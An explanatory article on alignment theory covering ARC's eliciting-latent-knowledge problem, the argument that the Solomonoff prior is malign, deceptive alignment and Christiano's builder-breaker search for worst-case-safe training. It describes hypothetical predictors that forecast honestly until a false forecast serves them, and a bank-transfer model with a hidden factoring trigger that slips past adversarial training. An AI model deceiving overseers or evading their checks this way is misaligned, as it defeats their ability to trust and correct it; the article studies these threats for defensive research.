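# Malign Learned Predictors, Eliciting Latent Knowledge and Worst-Case Alignment Methods

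## Predictors, hypotheses and the problem of hidden knowledge

A predictor is a model trained to forecast observations, such as what a camera will show after someone takes a given action. Developers build one by adjusting a model until its forecasts fit past data. This selects for accuracy but does not determine how the model achieves it. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, see two dangers here. First, a predictor may hold information that its forecasts do not reveal. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting that information out. Second, a predictor may forecast well because part of its computation has its own goal and stands to gain influence from people's trust. The literature calls such a part malign.

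The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on aligning future machine learning systems with human interests, posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in 2021. In *returning to arc*, Paul Christiano, who returned as executive director in 2026, describes ARC's current aim as finding mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do and using them to detect and correct misalignment.

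### Bayesian mixtures

Both dangers are easiest to state for a kind of predictor whose inner workings are entirely open to view, the Bayesian mixture. It starts from a list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis h is a complete forecasting rule: given everything observed so far, it gives a probability to each thing that could come next. Each also has a prior weight w(h), a positive number fixed before any data arrives, and the weights add up to one. The mixture's forecast for an outcome x is the weighted average of what the hypotheses give it:

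P(x) = w(h₁)·h₁(x) + w(h₂)·h₂(x) + …

After x occurs, the predictor multiplies each weight w(h) by the probability that h gave to x, then divides by P(x) so that the weights again add up to one. Averaging and reweighting step by step gives the same result as applying the rules of probability to the whole sequence at once (Sterkenburg 2026, *Solomonoff induction*).

Suppose a camera records every hour whether a corridor lamp is on. One hypothesis, with prior weight 0.8, treats the lamp as a coin toss and gives "on" a probability of 0.5. The other, with prior weight 0.2, is that the switch sticks, and it gives "on" a probability of 0.9. The mixture forecasts "on" with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. The lamp turns out to be on. The coin-toss hypothesis now has weight 0.40/0.58, or about 0.69, and the sticky-switch hypothesis has 0.18/0.58, or about 0.31. If the lamp were also on for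 the next two hours, the sticky-switch hypothesis would lead by about 0.59 to 0.41. If the lamp had instead been off in the first hour, the weight of the sticky-switch hypothesis would have dropped to about 0.05, because it gave "off" a probability of only 0.1.

Forecasts like these are usually scored by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, added up over time. Sterkenburg proves that the mixture's total log loss never exceeds that of any hypothesis h on its list by more than −log w(h), however long the sequence runs. This is because the probability that the mixture gives to the whole sequence is a sum of nonnegative terms, one of which is w(h) times the probability that h gives it. A low prior weight therefore delays a good hypothesis but does not shut it out. In base-2 logarithms, a hypothesis with a prior weight of 0.2 can beat the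 mixture by at most 2.3 bits in total, and one with a prior weight of one in a million by at most about 20 bits.

The update uses only the probabilities that the hypotheses gave to the observations. In the lamp example, a third hypothesis might also give "on" 0.9 but attribute this to a watchman who dislikes the dark. Each hour would multiply its weight and that of the sticky switch by the same number, so the ratio between them would always stay at its prior value. Marcus Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* makes the general point that the total weight of all the hypotheses that agree with the true process should approach one as data accumulates, which leaves open how they divide that total. A hypothesis containing a goal-directed reasoner would also keep its share, so long as it forecast as well as the harmless ones.

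Whether a mixture contains anything of the kind depends on its list of hypotheses. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, has the broadest list. It includes essentially every forecasting rule that a computer program can express, and a rule's prior weight roughly halves with each bit added to its shortest program. Nobody can run this predictor. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that no program can learn to forecast every computable sequence. For any forecasting program, a computer can generate a sequence of zeros and ones by always choosing next a symbol to which the program gave a probability of no more than one half. The program never learns to forecast that sequence. The weights are also less objective than they look, because program length depends on the programming language. Sterkenburg notes that two choices of language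 can lead to probabilities for the same sequence that differ by any ratio.

### How far a trained network resembles a mixture

A neural network is a large set of numerical parameters and contains no explicit list of weighted hypotheses. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly adjusts these parameters to reduce the error on the training data. The comparison with a mixture still has a precise basis, which *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) sets out before testing its limits. If each training sequence is generated by drawing a task at random according to some prior weights and then sampling data from that task, the Bayesian mixture over the tasks achieves the lowest possible average log loss. A network that reached this loss would have to make the same forecasts as the mixture. Its parameters would stay fixed while it processed a new sequence, and the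 equivalent of reweighting the tasks would happen within its computation.

Real training does not reach that minimum. Li and Teng call the gap η, measured in bits of log loss, and bound the squared error it adds. Averaged over tasks weighted by their prior, the added error is at most of the order of η. In a single task with prior weight w, it can be of the order of η/w, and they prove that no better general guarantee exists.

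Their construction for the lower bound shows how a network can have a nearly perfect training score and still fail completely in rare circumstances. Suppose a history of zeros and ones has a probability of one in a million under the mixture, and the network's next 10,000 forecasts after that history are replaced with 50/50 forecasts. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, but the history appears in training only one time in a million, so the whole change adds at most 0.01 bits to the expected loss. In an environment that always produces that history, all 10,000 forecasts are worthless. The theorem describes what could happen in the worst case and gives no reason to think that gradient descent tends to find such networks.

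It is hard to measure how closely existing networks follow the Bayesian rule. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that nobody knows the correct Bayesian answer for ordinary language, so researchers cannot tell real Bayesian computation from learned heuristics or memorised templates. They can make this distinction on artificial data. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites work in which transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, tracked the Bayesian forecast within the families of functions they were trained on and departed from it outside them. The paper itself uses the Bayesian forecast as a reference for testing a network, without assuming anything about whether the network matches it.

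More loosely, each hypothesis can be compared to a whole network, or to the function that a network computes, with training doing the updating. For functions that fit a training set, Mingard (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, estimated how often stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the usual variant of gradient descent, which works through the data in small random batches) would end at a given function, and how often random sampling of the parameters would. The two probabilities correlated closely, with smaller differences that depended on the training settings. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the stronger claim, that training draws a sample from the Bayesian posterior (the distribution that updating on the data would produce), "likely false for real-world neural networks". One training method does satisfy it in principle, but only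 after unrealistically long runs. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, reach an intermediate conclusion, that late in training SGD settles into a modified version of the posterior that accounts for which parameter settings it can reach from where it is. The amount of data also seems to matter. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) finds, across three architectures and two datasets, that SGD's advantage over random sampling in handling new cases generally shrinks as the training set grows.

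Even if the strong claim were true, a sample from the posterior would still be a single function, whereas a mixture keeps all its hypotheses and averages them. Describing a network as containing hypotheses that gain and lose weight is therefore an idealisation, and arguments that depend on exact weights apply to networks only with caution. The lesson of the watchman applies more easily, because a training loss computed from forecasts, like the Bayesian update, cannot distinguish between two internal accounts of the world that lead to the same forecasts on the training data. Only the built-in biases of the architecture and training method, which act as the prior, could favour one over the other.

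### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem using an imaginary security system called the SmartVault. The vault is a building with a diamond inside, a camera that films the room, and many actuators, which are devices that can move or switch things to stop a thief. The owner can watch the video but does not know how to operate all the actuators against a sophisticated robbery, so an AI system does it. The system relies on a predictor, which takes the video so far and a candidate sequence of actions and forecasts the video that would follow. People judge how good the forecast videos look, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and executes the one whose forecast this model rates highest.

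The owner can follow some action sequences, but many are too complicated. One of these may swap the diamond for a fake, or let a thief take it behind a screen that shows the camera a picture of the untouched room. The forecast video would then look the same as if the diamond were safe. Because the search evaluates plans only by their video, it can't rule out such a plan, and it may well choose one if fooling the camera is easier than stopping the thief.

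Christiano and colleagues favour adding more cameras, which would help up to a point, but do not rely on them. One reason is that sufficiently complex plans might defeat any set of sensors. Another is that the owner would be adding sensors to guard the diamond against the owner's own security system.

Their answer starts from how the predictor gets its forecasts right. Suppose the thief puts up the screen and takes the diamond, and the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will go on showing a diamond. The screen must have affected its computation, because a predictor that took no account of the screen would have forecast that the camera would show the theft. This is latent knowledge, information that a model uses internally but that its ordinary outputs do not reveal. Christiano and colleagues list signs that a model "knows" something, without claiming to have a formal definition.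 One sign is that some feature of the computation reliably correlates with the fact in question, and that this correlation causes the model to forecast better. They also restrict themselves to clear cases, such as a thief who swaps the diamond in a moment and carries it away. They set aside puzzles about what makes it the same diamond, such as when a thief replaces it atom by atom over many years.

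"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes getting at the predictor's latent knowledge by asking for it. It describes the predictor as working in two stages, where the first works out what is happening and the second turns the result into video. An extra component called the reporter is attached to the first stage. It takes a question in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and answers it by reading the predictor's internal state. An owner who hears "no" can reject the plan without knowing how the theft would have worked.

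ELK is the problem of training the reporter so that its answers match what the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues require that a solution take about as much computation to train as the predictor alone, and that the combined system run about as fast and forecast about as well. Otherwise developers would have a commercial reason to leave the reporter out. The system must also never give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another.

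The difficulty is that people can supply correct training answers only for situations they understand. In those situations, a reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge gives the same answers as one that works out what a human viewer of the video would believe. In harder situations the two reporters give different answers, but nobody can write down the correct ones to train on.

### A reporter that misstates and a predictor that schemes

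In the screen example, the predictor works correctly. It forecasts the video accurately, and its internal state represents the theft. If the owner still gets the answer that the diamond is safe, the fault lies in the reporter. A better reporter would completely solve the problem, so the research question is how to train one.

A strategic predictor creates a different problem, because its forecasts can be deliberately false. Part of the computation behind them has a goal and a model of the people who use the forecasts. It forecasts accurately for as long as accuracy preserves its influence, then produces a false forecast at a moment it chooses. The forecast for some plan might show a diamond on its pedestal when the real camera would show an empty pedestal, and by the time the owner sees the real video, the system has carried out the plan. The reporter's task is also harder, because the case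 for reading a predictor's internal state assumes that the state is there to represent the world. That assumption may fail for a strategic predictor, since part of its state might be there to deceive whoever reads it.

Christiano and colleagues make a related distinction, "very tentatively", between two sources of difficulty in ELK. Ontology identification is the task of matching the concepts in a predictor's model of the world to human ones when the predictor only makes inferences in that model. Learned optimisation covers predictors that themselves run searches or learning processes. Most of their report deals with ontology identification, though they were unsure whether it made up 50% or 5% of what remained to solve. They also doubted that the two could be separated cleanly, and were sceptical of research that assumes one away to work on the other. Their distinction also differs from the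 one between a misstating reporter and a strategic predictor. For example, a predictor that trains a small special-purpose model to work out how objects in the vault will collide involves learned optimisation but need not be strategic.

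## How manipulative hypotheses could come to dominate a predictor

A malign hypothesis can keep its share of a Bayesian mixture by forecasting well. To dominate, it must also have a larger prior weight than the honest hypotheses that make the same forecasts, or the training procedure must find it first. Paul Christiano argued for the first possibility in a 2016 blog post about Solomonoff induction, and people were still changing their minds about the argument in 2025. The second possibility arises in ordinary machine learning, where a search over neural networks might settle on one that pursues its own goal.

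### Worlds inside short programs

Christiano's argument concerns the universal prior, the weights that Solomonoff induction gives to programs before it sees any data. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* defines it by sampling. Toss a fair coin to write a program one bit at a time, and run the result on a computer that can execute any program. A particular program p, with a length of ℓ(p) bits, comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)). The prior probability of a sequence x is then

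M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all programs p whose output starts with x,

where no program is the beginning of another. Running time appears nowhere in the formula. A program that takes longer than the age of the universe to print its first symbol loses nothing to one that prints it at once.

Very short programs can therefore compute whole worlds, and the first premise is that life evolves in some of these worlds and spreads. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, estimates the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. In a suitable programming language, the rule takes about 4 bytes. Xu guesses that 8 bytes could describe a starting pattern that eventually produces intelligent beings, and that 2 more could specify which cell to read and how often. He rounds the total to about 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000.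 There is little evidence for the 8-byte guess. People have found a ten-cell pattern that grows forever and, in a variant of the game, a twelve-cell pattern that copies itself, but both are far simpler than a civilisation.

A further premise is that the inhabitants can draw conclusions about the program that contains them. If their physics is simple, they can infer that it has a noticeable weight in the universal prior and that their actions affect the prior's forecasts. A program has to specify both the world it computes and what it prints, such as the state of one cell every thousand steps. The inhabitants can't see which rule selects the output, but they can rank the possible rules by simplicity and take control of the places that the simplest ones would read.

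They also need a motive, such as caring about events in other worlds, some of which contain people who use the universal prior to make decisions. Finally, they must be able to find these people, by simulation or reasoning, and work out what data the people have fed into their predictor. Suppose all this holds, and one of these people owns the SmartVault. The inhabitants make their cell reproduce the vault's video bit by bit, and their program predicts the camera correctly for years. Then the owner considers a plan that would give the inhabitants something they want. The cell shows a diamond on its pedestal for that plan, whatever the real camera would show.

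As Xu points out, a program that forecasts well and then turns manipulative contains no instruction to turn, so it needs no extra length for one. The program specifies the physics of a universe and a rule for reading forecasts from it. The universe's inhabitants work out for themselves the plan to give accurate forecasts until a false one would benefit them. Each false forecast reduces the program's weight, which limits how often they can do this.

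### Counting the bits

The honest competitor computes our universe, finds the camera in it and translates the camera's state into output. If one program is n bits shorter than the other, it keeps an advantage of 2^n to one as long as their outputs match. The figures below are invented to illustrate the comparison.

| What the program has to specify | Honest program | Manipulative program |
|---|---|---|
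| Physics and starting conditions of a world | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| Where and how to read off the output | 150 bits | 60 bits |
| Inhabitants who try to influence forecasts (one civilisation in 1,000) | none | 10 bits |
| The forecast they choose to influence (one in a trillion) | none | 40 bits |
| Total | 350 bits | 310 bits |

The manipulative program is 40 bits shorter here, so it has about a trillion times the weight. If the honest program could find and read the camera in 70 bits instead of 150, it would be 40 bits shorter than the manipulative one, and the odds would reverse.

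Specifying how to read the camera's data in terms of physics takes many bits because the camera is an arbitrary object, a particular device on a particular planet that stores its data in a format chosen by its manufacturer. The inhabitants of the other world design their signal so that a short rule will pick it up. They still have to reproduce this camera's data, but they choose only among sequences that somebody feeds into this kind of predictor before an important decision. The literature calls the resulting reduction in bits the anthropic update. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion would define the prior in a programming language that favours the inhabitants' own world. Ignoring all the others gains the inhabitants 20 to 30 bits. They gain another 10 bits if only one decision in a thousand is important enough to be worth influencing.

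Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, quotes a tidier comparison by Wei Dai, which assumes that both worlds have the same laws of physics. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest description of x. Specifying the real planet takes K(laws) + K(its starting conditions) + K(its location) bits. Specifying a replica built by another civilisation takes K(laws) + K(that civilisation's starting conditions) + K(the replica's location) bits. If the two sums are about equal and the civilisation runs a trillion replicas, the replicas together outweigh the original by a trillion to one.

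Wyeth had earlier rejected the argument because the other civilisation must also specify the planet. Wyeth's view changed because Solomonoff induction does not assume that a computer inside the world is doing the predicting. Under its assumptions, the data could come from inside a star. An honest program therefore needs extra bits to specify that its data come from a sensor on an inhabited planet, while a civilisation that cares only about decision-makers supplies most of that information without extra bits. Wyeth still guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". The other world would have to be simple and yet produce intelligent life quickly, because specifying a very late moment takes bits. Its inhabitants would need vast computing power and a strong interest in worlds they can never visit. Even then, the hypothesis containing them would not start with much more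 weight than the alternatives, and it would lose weight over time.

### Whether the inhabitants could control what they print

Michael Cohen replied to Christiano that the inhabitants could not deliberately control their program's output. The output has no effect on the world the program computes, so the inhabitants could not learn by experiment which rule derives the output from their world. For any program that prints a 1 in some situation, there is also an equally short program that prints a 0 in that situation.

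Christiano replied that the inhabitants can write the same sequence in many places and formats at once, such as the frequencies of very energetic photons or star-sized clumps of matter, so they do not have to rely on one guess about how it will be read. Any program that reads one of these copies will print the sequence. A program that swaps zeros and ones will print it inverted and fail to match the camera from the start, so it will be eliminated without affecting the forecast. The same uncertainty about reading rules applies to the honest program. For Christiano, the comparison therefore depends on whether a larger share of the possible rules would pick up a deliberate signal than would pick up one old camera.

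I find no reply of Cohen's to that point as strong as another objection, which grants the inhabitants their signal.

A program could apply the restriction to important decisions directly. It would search possible worlds for sequences that matter to decision-makers and print them in proportion to their weight, with no inhabitants who could manipulate the output. Cohen roughly estimated that the manipulative route takes 96 bits: 18 for a world with reasoners, 18 for an output that has not begun when they appear, 40 for good guesses about the reading rule, 15 for the decision to print such sequences and 5 for the decision to deviate. He put the direct program at 30 bits, and a gap of 66 bits would leave the manipulators with a negligible share.

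Cohen's ranges were wide, though. The low ends of the five figures add up to 47 bits, and the high end for the direct program was 100, although Cohen expected the errors to go mostly in the same direction. Christiano thought the manipulators would have the advantage, because a rule for finding a signal that someone designed to be found should be simpler than a rule for recognising an important decision. Both sides are guessing, and each bit changes the odds by a factor of two.

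They also disagreed about whether the inhabitants would have a motive to make false forecasts. Inhabitants who believed that their world existed only while its output stayed accurate would regard a false forecast as suicide. Christiano answered that people would reason about the universal prior in the abstract rather than run all these programs, so there would be nothing to switch off. This answer requires a civilisation's choices to affect people who merely reason about it, and Christiano accepted that if no agents act on that basis, "the whole argument breaks down".

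Civilisations with opposing aims might also cancel each other out. Xu suggests that a hundred civilisations of equal weight could avoid this by each acting with a probability of 1%, giving each a 1% chance of taking everything. They lose little weight by acting rarely if their initial lead is large. In one of Christiano's examples, manipulators with 1,000 times the weight of the honest program hold 99.9% of the total weight, and they still hold 99.8% if they act only half the time.

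### An honest predictor that believes it is in a simulation

David Matolcsi (2024) makes the argument without the universal prior in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*. Imagine a superintelligent predictor that always gives its honest best forecast. People ask it whether, in ten years, their president will approve of having gone to war with neighbouring aliens or of having given in to them. The predictor calculates that simulating a predictor at such a moment takes few resources, that some civilisations would run millions of these simulations, and that it is therefore probably in one. Whoever runs the simulation can reward one answer by showing a president who later approves of that choice. If the aliens' values are more common among civilisations than human values, the predictor forecasts approval for giving in.

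No part of this predictor has a goal. The manipulation works through the probabilities it assigns to hypotheses about the world. The universal prior changes only how simulations are weighted, so that one simulation in a place with a very short description can count as much as millions elsewhere.

Matolcsi thinks the main mistake is asking for probabilities when the decision depends on expected values. Suppose the predictor is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, but the decision matters a million times more if the world is real. Weighted by importance, the real case counts for 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 and the simulated case for 0.99. Someone who cares about the consequences should act as if the world were real, and a forecast that mostly describes simulations is of little use to them. The predictor's owner therefore has a reason to change the question as well as the prior. Matolcsi thinks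 that probably none of this matters in practice, at least in the medium term.

Vanessa Kosoy is more concerned. In a review of Xu's essay, Kosoy argues that the threat applies to any sufficiently powerful system that favours simple explanations, frames its hypotheses directly in terms of its own observations, and can reason well about which civilisations are likely to exist. Such a system would have to rely on a long chain of abstract reasoning about another world, but would not have to compute that world in detail.

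### What a limit on computation changes

Limits on computing power make it harder for manipulative hypotheses to dominate a predictor that actually has to run. In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that no program can compute the universal prior, so inhabitants of a computable world can't simulate anyone who uses it. At best they can find people who use a practical substitute, and people who want answers in reasonable time will prefer fast programs. A program that computes a whole world, including irrelevant galaxies, is a poor candidate. The inhabitants also face a timing problem. To see what the predictor will do, they must simulate a world whose predictor runs their own program, and a simulation of oneself always lags behind. By the time the simulation reaches the output they hoped to control, that output is already in their past.

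A reply beneath the essay compares the inhabitants to an expert, one of ten advising a government, who can guess how the government weighs advice without building a copy of it. On this view, a malign hypothesis has to predict more efficiently than the system that contains it. That would be impossible inside a predictor that made the best possible use of its computation, but the predictors people build fall short of this. nostalgebraist doubts that the idealised case is a safe guide here, because an idealisation can omit small details that matter. For example, a model that leaves out the thin layers of air around a wing gets the forces on the wing badly wrong, even though those layers occupy almost no space.

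A prior can also penalize running time. The speed prior, as Xu describes it, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a program that takes 2^200 steps is penalized as if it were 200 bits longer. That would erase the 40-bit lead in the invented example if the honest program were fast, but the honest program computes a universe too. A comment on Wyeth's essay points out that time limits will usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis. The programs that remain are shortcuts and approximations, and one of them may be a general learning procedure that finds further shortcuts as it runs. A comment on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* questions whether such a procedure could work out what the manipulators want without running their world, since it would still need to know what output they had chosen.

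### Reasoners that a training procedure might find

In machine learning, a malign hypothesis can arise without involving another universe. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) calls the training procedure, usually gradient descent, the base optimizer, and calls a trained model that is an optimizer a mesa-optimizer. Training adjusts the model based on its behavior, so the model's own objective may differ from the one that training rewards. In *Deceptive Alignment*, part of the same work, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues describe how such a model could come to represent the training objective and learn that training will modify it if it scores poorly. It would then have a reason to score well, which for a predictor means forecasting accurately, even if its own objective was different. The model's objective must also extend beyond the current forecast, or it would gain nothing by waiting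 to pursue it.

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Evan Hubinger (2019) gives a simplicity argument for why training might produce a manipulative predictor instead of a plain forecaster. Powerful search procedures with simple objectives can be very short, so the shortest program that solves a hard enough task may well be one of them. Most simple objectives are not the intended one, and many would be easier for the program to achieve if training selected it. Hubinger adds that the argument does not carry over straightforwardly to real machine learning systems. *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment*, a summary of Hubinger's later case, reaches a similar conclusion about simplicity and calls the claims "somewhat speculative". It also says that deceptive models use more computation, but that a penalty on computation would probably reduce performance too much to be a workable defence.

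In *Open question*, Christiano (2018) considered the case where predictors are selected only for using little computation. He asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit (a loop-free network of logic gates) that predicts a person's behaviour to a given accuracy could contain a reasoner that predicts well only for its own ends. He suspected that it could not. Such a reasoner uses some gates to decide whether to predict well, and on the test cases the answer is always yes. Replacing those gates with a fixed "yes" would make the circuit smaller and just as accurate, so the original was not the smallest.

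This is hard to turn into a proof because the reasoning and the forecasting may be entangled. In an extreme case, cryptography could hide the circuit's structure so that no efficient procedure could find the gates to remove. A smaller circuit might still exist, but a proof could not rely on an efficient method for building it.

Hubinger's answer depends on circuits that learn. Suppose the smallest circuit for a varied set of tasks searches for a good policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and then runs it, and that on one of the tasks this search returns a deceptive policy. If we combine the tasks into one large task that begins by drawing one of them at random, the smallest circuit for the large task is the same circuit as before, and it still runs the deceptive policy when that task comes up. Selecting for size removes wasted gates from the search, but it doesn't make the search favor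 small policies.

Critics asked why the smallest circuit would search when it could store the finished policies. Hubinger replied that storage grows with the number of tasks. If a search took a million gates and each stored policy took a thousand, the search would be smaller for anything over a thousand tasks. This shows that learning can take fewer gates than storing policies, but not that what the circuit learns will be deceptive. Another comment on Hubinger's essay notes that the proof uses no property of deception and would work for any other behaviour. The proof establishes that if a set of tasks has a deceptive smallest circuit, then one combined task has one too, but it assumes that the first circuit exists.

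### What carries over to trained models

If simple worlds can produce suitable civilisations, the universal prior includes malign hypotheses by construction, and the dispute is about how much weight they have. A trained network need not contain any. Gradient descent would have to build a malign reasoner from a limited number of parameters, and that reasoner would have to work within the computation available for each forecast. A network of realistic size cannot run a Game of Life until a civilisation appears, so the bit counts and the trillion-to-one odds do not apply to trained networks.

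Accuracy is also a weak test for trained networks, and a network could arrive at a malign strategy that its developers never specified. Matolcsi's argument could also apply to a trained model capable enough to follow it, since it requires beliefs about simulators but not a simulated world. The argument does not establish how much credence such a model would give those beliefs.

Even a proof that smallest circuits are safe would leave most of this problem open. Christiano observes that almost all realistic learning methods are strongly biased toward simplicity, for instance because a network reuses the same parameters in many places. Xu reports that Christiano applies roughly the same argument to the prior implicit in neural networks, which is one reason for trying to replace that prior with one chosen by humans.

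## The builder-breaker method and the demand for worst-case solutions

Nobody knows how likely training is to produce a malign predictor. The bit counts for the universal prior are guesses, and nobody has a rough count for neural networks. In a 2021 essay on his research method, Christiano proposed looking for a training algorithm that would be safe whatever the odds, rather than studying real models until the odds become clearer. He wanted an algorithm for which nobody could tell a plausible story ending in "egregious misalignment", by which he meant an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. It also had to compete with unsafe methods on cost. He guessed there was a 25–50% chance of finding one.

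Christiano and colleagues organise the search as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker tries to show that it could go wrong, beginning with a test case, which is a possible world described only in the details that matter, chiefly how the trained model works inside. The builder says what the strategy ought to produce in that world, and the breaker describes something worse that training might produce instead. The builder can still argue that this story is implausible, and can demand more detail that might expose a contradiction. If the builder wins that argument, the breaker needs a new test case; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy. One person can play both parts, as Christiano did when he alternated between devising algorithms and thinking of ways they could fail.

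### A round about bank transfers

Suppose a bank trains a model to approve or refuse transfers, and a single bad approval could ruin the bank. The builder proposes adversarial training, in which a second model, the searcher, looks for ruinous transfers that the first one approves. The developers add these to the training data, retrain the model and repeat the search until the searcher has found nothing for a month.

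The breaker imagines that the trained model has a goal of its own and approves a ruinous transfer only if the payment reference contains the two prime factors of an enormous number. Checking the factors takes one multiplication, but finding them is so hard that the searcher never produces such a reference. The builder wanted a model that never approves a ruinous transfer. Training cannot distinguish the two models, because they give the same answer to every transfer the searcher can come up with. The breaker then imagines that a thief obtains the factors years later and uses them to get a ruinous transfer approved.

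The builder might object that training would never produce such a model. In a 2018 post on worst-case performance, Christiano argued that gradient descent makes part of a model intelligent only by exercising it on the training data. A scheme for robbing the bank that had never run in training would therefore not be competent enough to work. The breaker must then revise the story so that the scheming part runs on every transfer. During training, it looks for the factors, doesn't find them, and infers that a correct answer will keep the model in use. On the day of the robbery, it looks again and finds them. This story is consistent with Christiano's argument, so the proposal fails, even if neither player thinks the outcome is at all likely.

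The breaker could also have made the case without the factoring problem. In the same post, Christiano imagined that the Nth way for a model to fail takes 2^N seconds to find. Finding the 25th would take just over a year and the 35th more than a thousand years, and the world outside the laboratory can produce far more kinds of input than any searcher can.

In the next round the builder might let the developers look inside the model and train away any suspicious check they find. Christiano also worried that, after many repetitions, this training might remove the failures people can understand and leave the ones they can't. He thought developers who were at all unsure of their methods should treat a single catastrophic failure found this way as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

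### What the breaker has to show

A counterexample only has to be possible, even if it is improbable. In one test case, Christiano and colleagues consider a predictor that reasons by calculating probabilities over a web of linked variables. They expect real networks to be messier, but such a predictor is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible, so "our training strategy is not allowed to fail" if the predictor works that way.

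In 2021, Christiano tested a story by asking whether it contradicted anything he knew about the real world. One of his stories, in which an AI forecasts by simulating the world atom by atom, failed because the simulation would have to include the computer running it, which is impossible in full detail. A weaker version passed, in which the AI models some things roughly but still uses concepts that are more basic than human ones, or simply alien to humans. The builder can also dismiss a story that requires the model to be too weak to understand language or roughly what people want, because Christiano was concerned with capable models. If every algorithm seems to fail, researchers may add an assumption about the world that they are prepared to defend, and discard the stories that violate it.

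In ELK, the breaker must show that a model gave an unambiguously wrong answer while knowing better. The model must therefore have understood the question. Christiano and colleagues would accept that it did if it could predict how people would answer almost any further question about what the words mean.

Neither player has to be precise at the start. The breaker first tries to defeat a whole family of strategies with one story, and the builder adds details only if the family survives. Both may leave things vague, as mathematicians leave steps out of a proof, provided they could fill them in. But nobody can completely specify a story about the world the way a theorist can write down every point and line of a graph on which an algorithm runs slowly. Christiano thought early cryptography was closer to his situation, since people told stories about how an eavesdropper might learn a secret before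 they had exact definitions of secrecy.

The game can end with an algorithm that nobody can break, or with a test case that defeats every algorithm and makes people doubt that the problem has a solution. The first result would not prove the algorithm safe, because there could be a plausible failure that nobody has thought of. Christiano expected at best some convincing arguments and several years of unsuccessful attempts to find a plausible failure.

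Experiments come late because thinking of one consistent way for an algorithm to fail is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice. Experiments can also mislead, since a method that relies on people being able to outsmart an AI might pass every test on today's models and stop working soon after AI overtakes people in some crucial area. Christiano and colleagues feared there would be little warning of this and little time to develop a replacement. Once an algorithm looks good on paper, Christiano wanted experiments to measure what theory cannot, such as whether the safe version needs 1.01 times the resources of the unsafe one or 101 times. He expected applied work eventually to outweigh theory by orders of magnitude, and wanted both to proceed in parallel, partly because he saw about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming.

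### Where the worst-case standard came from

The dates are only limited evidence that the malign prior led Christiano to this standard, though the link is plausible because the malign prior is such an extreme example of a predictor going wrong.

The demand that safety methods keep working as AI improves is older than Christiano's 2016 post on the universal prior. In a survey of alignment research areas, Taylor and co-authors (2016) rejected solutions that depend on a system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. They cited a 2015 discussion by Christiano. Christiano also raises the two concerns separately in *AI alignment topics*, an undated list of research he hoped to fund. In one entry, he asks for worst-case guarantees in learning systems. In another, "benign induction", he asks for a way of learning that avoids the pathological hypotheses in Solomonoff induction, or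 for a clear explanation of why they won't be a problem.

In the 2018 post, Christiano cared about the worst case because a powerful system could quickly do irreversible damage, so good average performance was not enough. He thought the difficulty of ensuring good worst-case performance was one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with familiar machine learning might be impossible. He already considered strategic behaviour, but as a result of ordinary selection. He imagined aliens who simulate human evolution to obtain a mathematician. The humans they take out solve every problem they are given, perhaps only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

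In that 2018 post, "worst case" meant the worst input that a given trained model might encounter. By 2021 it also covered the worst model that training might produce and the worst facts about how networks learn. A guarantee about the worst input could come from testing or verifying a finished model, but the broader guarantee requires an argument about the training algorithm itself.

Christiano most clearly connected the malign prior to the search for a worst-case algorithm in a 2020 post that argued for giving predictors a better prior. He was unsure how serious malign hypotheses would be in practice, but he saw a reasonable chance that they would cause trouble and thought they were a huge obstacle in theory. Even if they turned out not to be critical, he wrote, it would be worth looking for a solution that did not depend on unknown facts about future AI. He was using the worst-case standard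 as a reason to work on malign priors, not the reverse.

He put the two in the same order in the undated *Mundane solutions to exotic problems*. He wants techniques that are "indefinitely scalable" and work in any situation people can dream up, so he spends time on problems such as AI systems that reason about their own training. He uses these extreme cases to bring out a principle, and expects the eventual solution to look boring.

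In 2021 he gave mainly practical reasons for the method. Theory would give quicker feedback if a single story could settle a question, and toy cases are easier to think about than real networks. An algorithm that survived many different stories would also have a good chance of working on future AI whose design nobody can predict. He added that problems in theoretical computer science surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear understanding of why there isn't one, so even failure would show where the difficulty lies. His three main examples of broken proposals all involve plans that fool the cameras or knowledge that people cannot reach, and none of them needs a part of the predictor to have its own goal. When ARC announced the ELK report later that year, it presented the problem as part of a plan for solving alignment in the worst case.

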